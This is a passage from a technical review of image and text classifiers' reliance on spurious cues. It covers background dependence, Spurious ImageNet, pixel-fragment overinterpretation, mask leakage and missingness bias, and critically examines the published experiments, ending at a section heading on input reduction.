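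More recently trained networks still lose accuracy when the background changes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three methods of training a network on images paired with text. It fits a simple classifier to each network's output on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Accuracy was lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs by 17.2 points with the paper's own method, 18.1 with SigLIP and 18.7 with InfoNCE. Subtracting each method's loss on Mixed-Same leaves a background gap of 11.3 points for the paper's method, 11.1 for SigLIP and 12.1 for InfoNCE. SigLIP is marginally ahead on this measure, although the paper presents its own method as the most robust of the three.

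These gaps are only slightly smaller than those Xiao and colleagues found in their networks trained on the nine categories. Some of the dependence may come from the simple classifier, which learned from photographs whose backgrounds predict the label.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses a stricter comparison on 23,176 composite pictures of birds. It replaces the background with one of a different type, such as water instead of land, or with another of the same type, while keeping each bird at the same size and in the same place. It then measures the change in the network's margin, which is the score for its original answer minus the score for the alternative. In one set of comparisons across three networks, changing the background type moved the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the same-type replacement did.

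A new background of the same type moved the margin 60% to 72% as far as a background of the wrong type. Much of the change therefore came from replacing the scene, whatever the new scene's type. According to the paper, differences between scenes and traces of pasting limit any causal conclusion.

These results do not show whether a network relies on tracks to recognize a streetcar. ImageNet-9 groups streetcars and buses together as vehicles, so a network that needed tracks to tell them apart would still be marked correct if it called a streetcar a bus. Finding such errors requires searching within individual categories.

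### Backgrounds that produce a label by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories for features that can trigger a label even when the object is missing. They call these features harmful and distinguish them from ordinary context, which people also rely on.

Their method uses the last layer of a network, which computes each category's score as a weighted sum of about 2,000 internal values. Some of these values rise and fall together across the training photographs of a category. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding such groups, to split the score of category k for a photograph x into separate contributions:

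score_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α is one component's contribution. For "hummingbird", one component responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the category's training photographs.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase that component's contribution. For the feeder component, this produced an image of a feeder without a bird. For each category, a human reviewer examined the ten components whose generated images gave the highest confidence in that category, along with the training photographs that activated them most. This took about 45 seconds per category. After a second person checked the list of harmful features, 322 remained, in 233 categories.

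Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and plants "koala". They also labelled feeder photographs that show bees "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a category for bees.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this fault when the feature appears mainly with one category, but they can when two categories share it. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks labelled many fountains "fireboat".

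The researchers also made a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 harmful features. A network's score is the average chance that it assigns the category a higher probability for a real example than for a photograph showing only the feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A large network called ConvNeXt-L scored 0.80 when trained only on the usual 1,000 categories and 0.91 when trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate categories for bird feeders and flags.

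Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the training set, because networks of different designs make the same ones. However, their selection of photographs favours this conclusion. They kept only photographs that at least two of four networks mislabelled, so a feature that misled just one network was less likely to be included in the test.

The dataset makes bird feeders a useful clue, but how heavily a network relies on them also depends on its design and training. Networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs scored between 0.65 and 0.88, not counting the one the researchers used to find the features, which scored 0.63.

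Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, looked for the same weakness in multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Their data include the 100 categories of Spurious ImageNet. They asked GPT-4 to list up to 32 things that often appear with each object. An object detector then ranked the photographs by whether they contained each of these things, and the researchers asked the multimodal models whether the object was present.

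This design measures both kinds of error. Llama 3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes, but 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Hosseini and colleagues report that all five models they tested depended significantly on such cues. Four of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the fifth, Qwen-3.5-9B, dates from 2026.

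These gaps are larger than a typical cue would produce, because the researchers selected the cue with the largest gap for each object. They also compared different photographs instead of altering the same one. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would make it harder to recognize regardless of the missing street. Hosseini and colleagues say their results can't be used to compare models directly.

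### Wrong predictions and other objects

In one photograph from *Shared Interest*, two whippets sit in a shopping cart. The ImageNet label is "shopping cart", but the network predicted "whippet", and the five patches lie on the dogs' faces. Boggust and colleagues classify this as an insufficient subset, meaning the network used only part of the annotated evidence and was wrong.

The photograph fits that definition only because the dogs are inside the cart's bounding box. If the box covers 50 pixels and the faces cover 10 of them, SC is 1 and GTC is 0.2. If the annotators had traced the cart and left out the dogs, SC and GTC would both be 0, and the same prediction would be a distractor. Neither name describes the case well, because the faces aren't part of the cart but are good evidence for "whippet".

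In another example, the network answered "dalmatian" because of a small region of black and white spots, although the dog had a different label. The network seems to have used part of the right object but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Boggust and colleagues' distractor example is a photograph labelled "moped", which the network labelled "church". The patches LIME highlighted lie on a church in the background. The network correctly identified something in the picture, but ImageNet allows only one label. LIME was explaining the answer "church", so its map doesn't show that the network failed to recognize the moped. The analyst could run LIME again for "moped" and check how high that label ranked among the network's answers. If "moped" was a close second, that would indicate that the network recognized both objects.

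Boggust and colleagues' prototype, which returns categories for the part of a photograph that a user brushes over, gives some evidence that the network responds to objects other than the labelled one. In a photograph of an otterhound with a person, brushing over the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Brushing over a stone wall returned categories such as "cliff".

The results for a hand were "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", perhaps because hands often appear in photographs of those objects. But the software always returns the best matches among 1,000 categories, even if none matches well. Its three best matches for the dog itself were all dog breeds, none of them otterhound.

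An error is easier to attribute to the model when the model names an object that isn't in the picture. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) constructed such cases for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP represents words and pictures as lists of numbers in the same space. The researchers set the initial weights for each ImageNet category to the representation of its name, trained them on ImageNet, and looked for unrelated concepts that the weights had grown to resemble. For "fire truck", one of these concepts was "firemen".

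They tested the link by making 1,000 pictures from each description with an image generator. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly labelled every picture made from "a photo of a peafowl". It correctly labelled only 5.3% of the pictures made from "firemen and a peafowl", and labelled 93.4% of them "fire truck".

The drop is large, but adding firemen changes more than one thing. The bird probably takes up less of the picture, and ImageNet has no category for firemen, so "fire truck" may be the closest available label for most of what the picture shows. Comparing these pictures with ones that show other people in the same positions, such as cooks or nurses, would help isolate the effect of the firemen.

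In Boggust and colleagues' example of context confusion, the network classified a trailer truck as a harvester. The important features, S, cover the truck and the field beside it. This looks more like a plain model error, since the dataset's label is right and the paper mentions no harvester in the picture.

The paper suggests that the field caused the error and that the network was otherwise using the right features. But LIME calculated the patches for the answer "harvester", so the patches on the truck also favoured that answer. The network may have treated the truck's body as part of a harvester, whether or not the field contributed. Pasting the truck onto a motorway would distinguish between the two explanations.

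The confuser example is another vehicle labelled "moped", which the network classified as a "motor scooter". S and the bounding box nearly coincide, so the location of the evidence doesn't help explain the error. The label may be wrong, the two categories may overlap, or the network may be unable to tell them apart. In many countries the legal difference depends on engine size or top speed, which can't be seen in a photograph. Similarly, the network classified a truck clearing snow as a "pickup" where the ImageNet label is "snowplow", and both descriptions could be right.

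### Label faults and model faults

"Whippet", "church" and "motor scooter" are all true or defensible descriptions of their photographs. Boggust and colleagues present the two moped cases as known problems with ImageNet's labels, which Beyer and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues had examined in 2020. But Boggust and colleagues picked these photographs to illustrate the patterns, so the proportion of defensible answers among them can't be used to estimate the proportion in ImageNet as a whole.

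ImageNet-9 gives a rough idea of how many errors involve closely related categories. The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues tested misclassified 22.4% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs, where it had to choose among 1,000 categories. It misclassified 3.8% of ImageNet-9's original photographs, where only the broad category counted. Many of its errors must therefore fall within a broad category, such as mistaking one dog breed for another or a "moped" for a "motor scooter".

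The difference doesn't measure how often labels are faulty, because mistaking one breed for another is often the model's error. Xiao and colleagues also kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box, which makes the set easier. An answer like "church" still counts as wrong under the broad categories, because it names a different object.

Some pairs of categories make errors unavoidable. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two categories called "maillot", and separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and for "notebook" and "laptop". If two categories were identical and equally common, even an ideal classifier would, on average, get only half of their photographs right. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so each such pair would add about 50 errors. A model could do better only by using some accidental difference between the two sets of photographs.

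Faults in the data can also make a poor prediction count as correct. Test software usually crops photographs before passing them to the network. Neuhaus and colleagues found that in categories such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped picture. A network that answers "puck" for a picture of hockey players and ice is then marked correct even though no puck is visible.

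Neuhaus and colleagues found these cases while testing a repair that removes the positive contributions of harmful features from a network's scores. The repair raised the network's Spurious ImageNet score from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They consider the small loss a good sign because several of the new errors were on photographs that the unrepaired network had classified correctly by relying on the surroundings.

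To check whether a wrong prediction is due to the model, an analyst can show the photograph to someone who doesn't know the official label and ask whether it shows a moped, a church, both or neither. An answer of "both" suggests that the single-label rule caused the error, while "I can't tell" suggests overlapping categories or a poor picture. If the person sees only the moped, the error is more likely the model's. Repeating the check on a random sample of correct predictions would also reveal missing objects like the puck, which a review of errors alone would miss.

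### A tennis court and the player on it

People's attention can also be a poor guide to the evidence for an answer. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents a saliency method for vision-language models, which write answers to questions about pictures. The method traces which parts of the picture contributed to each word of the answer, then combines the results into one map. Shen applied it to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with records of which parts of the same pictures people attended to.

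For a question about the type of tennis court in a photograph, the model's answer, clay, was correct. The saliency map highlights the orange surface and the court lines, while people had looked at the player. The two sets barely overlap, but the surface is much better evidence for clay than the player is. Here G contained what drew people's attention, and the model's salient set was closer to what a person would point to when asked to justify the answer.

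A second photograph shows people in a rowing boat, and the task is to say whether they are going forward or backward. Viewers looked mainly at the boat, while the map highlights the oars and the splash. Shen counts the model's answer, "backward", as correct and suggests that models can use different but equally valid evidence.

The model's written answers complicate this reading. In the court example, the model answered "clay" and then mentioned the orange surface and the visible lines. The map combines all the words in the answer, so it would highlight the surface and lines partly because the model described them. A map for the word "clay" alone would be more informative, as would recolouring the court green and asking the question again.

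Over the whole set of questions, GLIMPSE's maps had a weak but positive rank correlation with human attention (0.25), so the court example doesn't show that models and people generally attend to different things. Earlier work with another saliency method had found −0.20, although with a different model and perhaps different questions. On the model and questions used for GLIMPSE, the other methods Shen tried gave correlations between −0.15 and 0.17. The apparent agreement between people and a model therefore depends heavily on the saliency method.

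Shen also removed parts of each picture in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence in its answer fell. Removing the regions that people attended to reduced confidence slightly more than removing those that GLIMPSE marked. On average, the regions people looked at strongly affected the model's confidence, so the court example may not be typical.

Evidence that people overlook can also lead a model to the wrong answer. The same model answered "unisex" when asked which sex uses a restroom. The map shows that the sinks influenced this answer more than the urinal, which identified the room as a men's room. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about real photographs that contain misleading cues, and even the strongest models often relied on those cues. Training on artificial examples helped the models with new misleading cues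 but made them less accurate overall.

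## Pixel fragments that suffice for a classifier but not for people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues kept a small, scattered subset of each picture's pixels and replaced the rest with a neutral value. Networks still chose the right label with high confidence. People can recognize a helmet, a bird feeder or a row of sinks once a saliency map points to it, but they mostly could not choose the right label from these pixels, even when looking straight at them.

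Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. It differs from overfitting, where a network has learned details of its training pictures that don't recur elsewhere and so does worse on new pictures. An ordinary test reveals overfitting, but a network that overinterprets can do well on the test because the same patterns may occur in the test pictures too.

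Overlap scores can also fail to detect when pixels are enough for a classifier but not for people. If the scattered pixels all lie on the object, saliency coverage (SC) is 1 and the picture counts as a sufficient subset, even if nobody could name the object from those pixels. Carter and colleagues therefore showed fragments to people instead of comparing them with object outlines.

### Searching a large photograph

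The original search for sufficient input subsets (SIS), described above for beer reviews, runs the network once for every remaining feature each time it masks one. This is practical for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories such as "airplane", "bird" and "ship", because a search takes 30 to 60 seconds per picture. An ImageNet photograph prepared for the Inception v3 network has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, so one search would take about four billion runs.

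Batched Gradient SIS replaces most of these runs with an estimate:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence with respect to the mask. This estimates, for every pixel at once, how the confidence would change if that pixel began to fade out.
2. Mask the 100 pixels whose removal looks best for the confidence, meaning that it should raise it most or lower it least.
3. Repeat this until every pixel is masked, then restore the batches in reverse order up to the threshold, as in the original search.

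Processing an ImageNet photograph now takes about 900 gradient computations, and Carter and colleagues could process 32 photographs in one to two minutes. The faster method is approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to one pixel, while each step removes 100 pixels completely. The network may be able to do without either of two pixels but not both. The last step runs the network on the actual fragment, so the result is always sufficient, but it may still contain pixels that the network doesn't need.

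Both searches tend to remove pixels that count against the network's answer, so its confidence can rise as pixels are removed. On CIFAR-10, the networks were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident about fragments containing 5% of the pixels than about the full pictures. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this can happen with any method that scores features for a single category. In their hypothetical example, removing "denies" from a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain" could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. Some of the network's confidence in a pixel fragment may likewise come from the removal of pixels that counted against its answer.

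### Five per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. To reach 99% confidence, the networks needed on average 2.2% to 2.5% of a picture, or about 22 to 26 pixels. For the accuracy tests, the researchers kept a fixed 5% of each picture (51 pixels), taking the pixels the search had masked last. They compared these with 5% of the pixels chosen at random, and trained new networks on each kind of fragment.

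| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5%, original network | Random 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original ResNet18 lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when 95% of each picture was missing, but it did no better than guessing when the remaining pixels were chosen at random. A new ResNet18 trained on random fragments classified about half the pictures correctly, so even 51 arbitrary pixels contain a good deal of information about the category.

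Networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, which might explain why so few pixels were enough for 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. The average sufficient fragment grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture for ResNet18, and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures still reached the threshold. The adjustment relies on ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show that the confidence is reasonable for masked ones.

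### Four people and a hundred pictures

Four people tried to classify fragments of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each category. Networks had classified all the full pictures correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30% and 68.2% when shown half. People classify about 94% of full CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, according to an earlier estimate. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains why people did better than the 10% expected from guessing, since a blue fragment is likely to come from a picture of an airplane, a ship or a bird.

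The participants saw the smallest fragments first, so they couldn't have recognized them from having already seen fuller versions. Only four people took part, but the gap between 19% and 94% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

The comparison with the networks is somewhat unfair to people because the search chose the pixels to suit one particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's fragments to other networks trained on the same full pictures, those networks got only 25.8% to 29.2% right, much closer to the human participants' accuracy than to the first network's 94.8%. A search that chose pixels to suit people might keep an outline or an eye, and people might then do far better with the same number of pixels. The human test supports the claim that these fragments look meaningless to people, but it can't show how few pixels a person needs.

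### Plates, bamboo and the edges of photographs

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence. The average varied by category, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". The search can start only if the network is at least 90% confident about the whole photograph, which was true of 23,080 of the 50,000 validation photographs. These averages therefore exclude photographs that were difficult for the network.

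Many of the sufficient pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were along the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels were concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

Some of the border pattern may come from the search. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ResNet20's pixels gathered along the bottom edge because the software always broke ties between pixels the same way. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS also gave fragments with many edge pixels, while the original search gave a different distribution. All the ImageNet fragments come from the batched version.

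Carter and colleagues reply that every fragment is sufficient, whichever search found it, so the maps are accurate. The maps do accurately show sufficient fragments, but a photograph, like a beer review, can contain several, and which one is found depends partly on the search. The fragment's location therefore doesn't show that the network used the border more than the centre when it classified the whole photograph. The pixels that the plain gradient method rated most important were often among the first that the batched search discarded, so that method would also have given a different impression.

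The accuracy results are also weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first answer is right.

| Network | Full photographs | Selected 10%, original network | Random 10%, original network | Selected 10%, new network | Random 10%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
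| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The original ResNet-50 lost 31 points on its own fragments, so the near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to every network. Perhaps most surprisingly, a new Inception v3 that learned from random pixels scored only 6.9 points lower than one that learned from selected pixels (last column).

People might recognize many ImageNet photographs from a random 10% of their pixels. That is nearly 9,000 pixels spread evenly over the scene, and they preserve its rough layout and colours, much as a small thumbnail does. Carter and colleagues describe the selected ImageNet fragments as indiscernible to people, but they tested people only on CIFAR-10.

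### Fragments that fail on one network and train another

A new network can learn from one ResNet18's fragments even though a second, already trained ResNet18 classifies them poorly. The trained network's weights are fixed, so it can respond to a fragment only if the fragment happens to contain patterns it has already learned. Networks that start from different random weights evidently learn different patterns from the same pictures. A new network is trained on labeled fragments of every training picture, so it can learn whatever fragments with the same label have in common.

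Carter and colleagues infer that the fragments contain real patterns in the dataset and aren't specific to the network that selected them. They trained new networks on fragments from another design in all six combinations, and all six did well. The detailed figures suggest another possibility:

| Source of the 5% fragments | Source network on its own fragments | New networks of the two other designs |
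|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% and 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% and 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% and 92.6% |

The new networks' accuracy follows that of the source network. ResNet20 scored 94.9% on fragments from ResNet18, but only 92.5% when it learned from full pictures. Removing 95% of the pixels can't have added information about the object. But ResNet18 selected the pixels using the whole picture, so the selection may have passed its answer on to the new network. The selection may also have helped by removing misleading pixels, which is a milder version of the same effect.

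Comparing errors would help show whether the new network has learned to reproduce ResNet18's answers. It probably has if, when ResNet18 mistook a certain dog for a cat, the new network makes the same mistake on the dog's fragment far more often than a network trained on full pictures does. Carter and colleagues scored the new networks only against the true labels.

### How a mask can give away the answer

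Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain how this leak works. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right, and a saliency method correctly marks the object. An analyst greys out the marked pixels and trains a new network on the altered pictures. The object is gone, but the new network can still classify every picture correctly from the position of the grey patch.

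Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the category, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and X the picture after the analyst has filled them in. Then

I(X; C) = I(X; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X)

The left side is what a new network could learn about the category from the filled picture. The first term on the right is the contribution of the pixel values, which the analyst wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is what the mask would add beyond the filled picture. If all the missing pixels have the same grey value, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

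They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 that received only the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for the same kind of network on full pictures. Another small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the average colour, the same fill that Carter and colleagues used.

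In a more extreme case, *Attribution Mask* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures multiplied by a mask from another network, and two of them reached 100% accuracy on test pictures masked the same way. The masks probably encoded the labels, although the paper presents the perfect scores as evidence that the masks make the features easier to understand.

The problem also arises when one model learns to select features while a second learns to predict from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that the pair can encode the prediction in the selection. In the overinterpretation experiments, the selecting network was fixed, so the two networks could not develop such a code together, but the new network could still learn what the fixed network's selections indicated.

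To guard against leakage, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the category that the network predicted, even when it was wrong, so the true label of a misclassified test picture couldn't influence the fragment. *Don't be fooled* proves that selecting by the predicted category can't, on average, make the true label easier to predict than it is from the full input. It also shows that the selection can still reveal the predicted category. If the network is right 95% of the time, revealing its prediction is enough to produce accuracy of about 95%.

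In the ImageNet results, pixels selected to support one answer seem to have lost much of the evidence for the alternatives, as the leakage argument predicts, while random pixels keep some of it. When the new Inception v3 trained on selected pixels got its first answer wrong, the right label was among its next four answers 43% of the time. The figure was 59% for the network trained on random pixels and 72% for the original network on full photographs. These percentages follow from the top-1 and top-5 accuracies that Carter and colleagues report.

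The fragment-trained CIFAR-10 networks' scores on full pictures, which have no mask to use as a cue, offer a further clue. When training included the usual random crops and flips, networks trained on selected fragments scored 11% to 14%, barely above guessing. Those trained on random fragments scored 21% to 37%, although they had done far worse on fragments. Carter and colleagues point out that full pictures are unfamiliar to any network trained on fragments, but that applies equally to both groups and doesn't explain why the networks trained on selected fragments did worse. Without the crops and flips, the two ResNets showed the same pattern, but VGG16 scored 42% after training on selected fragments and 26% after training on random ones.

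Random pixels are the cleanest control in the study, because their positions carry no information about the category. New networks reached about 50% accuracy on random CIFAR-10 fragments and 64.5% on ImageNet, and this accuracy must come from patterns in the pictures themselves. The experiments don't show whether the further rise to 95% on CIFAR-10 came from better pixels, their positions, or both.

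Two additional tests would help show whether the shape of the mask leaks the class to the classifier. One is to train a network on the masks alone, with every kept pixel white and every other pixel black. The other is to fill the gaps less conspicuously. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They ranked saliency methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with the usual filling and 0.61 with the new one. Researchers still treat the leak as a problem, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes Rong and colleagues' test for this reason. With 95% of the pixels missing, however, averaging neighbours would spread a few colours over the whole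 picture, so the method would need checking before being used on fragments this small.

### Masked pictures are unfamiliar to a network

None of this affects the simplest finding, that the original networks gave confident, mostly correct answers to their own fragments. They had never trained on masked pictures, so they couldn't have learned a code in the positions of the remaining pixels. But a network trained only on complete photographs may behave erratically when most of the picture is missing.

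Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look like a picture with black squares. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the photograph was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one.

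Training on pictures with half the patches missing made the network much steadier. Vision transformers offer another solution, because they divide a picture into patches and process the patches as a set, so an analyst can leave some out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its answer or gave a related one when patches were left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of photographs that transformers classify correctly with patches removed but a ResNet-50 misclassifies with patches blacked out.

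The bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50, using eight different colours to fill the hidden patches, and the top-ranked patches agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen ones would. Boggust and colleagues' tyre, helmet and streetcar examples come from LIME on a network of this design, so LIME might have highlighted other patches with a different fill colour.

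A mask can even help a network that has never trained on masked pictures. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) measured how far accuracy fell when a mask covered the object itself. For objects with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less when the mask was plain black or grey, because the covered area still had the object's shape. Scattered pixels don't trace an outline, so this is less likely to matter for them.

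The CIFAR-10 results show signs of the same erratic behaviour. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with equal numbers of pictures in each category, the original ResNet20 scored exactly 10.00% on random fragments in every run, which is the score it would get by giving every fragment the same label. Compared with random fragments, a selected fragment is an exception that the search found among an enormous number of possible sets of 51 pixels.

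Carter and colleagues contrast their fragments with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. The pixels in a fragment keep their original colours, but the other 95% of the picture changes, and the search picks those changes for their effect on the network. A useful check would be to search a picture of a cat for a fragment that the network labels "truck" with 99% confidence. If such fragments are easy to find, a sufficient fragment for "cat" reveals little about how the network recognized the cat. If they are rare, the original finding is more convincing.

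Training new networks on fragments deals with unfamiliarity, since these networks are trained only on masked pictures, but it also lets them learn from the positions of the remaining pixels. Carter and colleagues' two kinds of test therefore have different weaknesses, and neither makes up for the other's. A network trained from the start on randomly masked pictures would provide a better test, because its training would include missing pixels but give it no chance to learn which pixels another network tends to select. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath use a model of this kind to compare saliency methods.

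### Fragments in newer networks

Carter and colleagues also ran their search on a vision transformer and published an example, which they took as a sign that transformers overinterpret too. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for small sufficient fragments in 1,000 ImageNet photographs using 15 networks, six of them transformers. Their software, ReX, hides large blocks first and then divides the useful ones into smaller pieces. A fragment counts as sufficient if the network's top prediction stays the same, however low its confidence.

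The largest transformer, EVA Giant, needed 5.4% of the photograph on average. Three networks from the ViT family needed 10% to 16%, and Inception networks needed 23% to 25%. Small fragments can therefore suffice for transformers as well as for older convolutional networks. The fragments also differed between networks. Kelly and colleagues measured their overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two fragments. It averaged between 0.14 and 0.30 for pairs of networks with different designs.

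The search method also matters. ReX found that Inception V3 needed 24% of the photograph just to keep its answer, whereas Batched Gradient SIS found 9% enough for 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues included only photographs that the network was already confident about, which explains some of the difference, but ReX's blocks probably explain some of it too. Kelly and colleagues also note that ReX's fragments almost always lie on or overlap the object, unlike the border pixels in the earlier work.

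Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, describe a method that fills the area outside the fragment with blurred and distorted copies of the same picture. It gradually adjusts a mask to keep the fragment small and the network's output close to the original. The fragment also has to work when the software shifts, rotates or recolours the composite picture. On a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, the method finds compact regions that people can interpret, and the two networks often need different ones. The blurred copy still shows the rough layout of the scene, so these regions need to supply less information than pixels on a grey background. But the result suggests that fragments look like meaningless specks partly because the earlier search allowed such fragments.

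This newer work confirms that small fragments suffice for transformers and that different networks need different fragments. It is weaker evidence for overinterpretation, which also requires the fragments to mean nothing to people. Kelly and colleagues didn't show their fragments to people or train new networks on them. They also painted over the missing pixels for every network, even though the transformers could have run without the missing patches.

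### Fragment size, errors and two attempted remedies

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that sufficient fragments were smaller for pictures a network misclassified than for those it classified correctly, at every confidence threshold they tried. The networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures, which should have made it harder to reach the threshold with few pixels. The researchers concluded that many errors come from relying too heavily on a small pattern.

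Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where misclassified photographs needed larger fragments than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6% of the photograph's area after allowing for differences between networks. The two studies used different pictures, networks and searches, but their different definitions of "sufficient" may best explain the conflicting results. Carter and colleagues compared only pictures classified above a fixed confidence level. Kelly and colleagues included photographs for which the network's top two answers scored almost equally, so hiding a few pixels could change the answer. Applying both definitions to the same networks would show whether this is why the results differ.

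It is also unclear what a small fragment indicates. Carter and colleagues treat larger fragments as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people recognized more pictures when they saw more pixels. Their human test covered fragments of 5%, 30% and 50%, so it doesn't show whether a fragment of 4% is more meaningful than one of 2%. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small fragments may indicate overfitting, but also that fragment size reflects how well a network classifies masked pictures. On the second interpretation, a small fragment could indicate robustness.

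The same doubt applies to the two remedies Carter and colleagues tried. The first was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. Five ResNet18s together scored 96.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for one, and needed larger fragments. However, a fragment that is enough for one network is rarely enough for another, so an ensemble would need more pixels even if none of its members had improved. In the published examples, the ensemble's fragments draw on those of the individual networks. Several meaningless patterns are less likely to occur together by accident, which is useful, but they aren't necessarily closer to the evidence a person would use.

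The second remedy, input dropout, blanks a random 20% of the pixels in every picture during training and testing. It also led to larger fragments. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary test pictures and rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. But on the newly collected pictures of CIFAR-10.1, it fell from 88.9% to 86.3%, and the other two networks also lost accuracy there. Dropout seems to have helped the networks recognize objects in damaged pictures, which resemble the blanked ones they trained on, but not in new photographs.

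## Text questions answered from a fragment of the input

Just as an image network can need only a few scattered pixels, a network that answers questions about a text can give the same answer when only one word of its input is left. Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the network's answer stays the same.

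They applied it to three tasks:

- SQuAD, where the network reads a paragraph and marks the words in it that answer a question;
- SNLI, where it reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral);
- VQA, where it answers a question about a picture.

The researchers shortened only the question or the hypothesis. The network still received the whole paragraph, premise or picture.

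### Reducing a question to "did"

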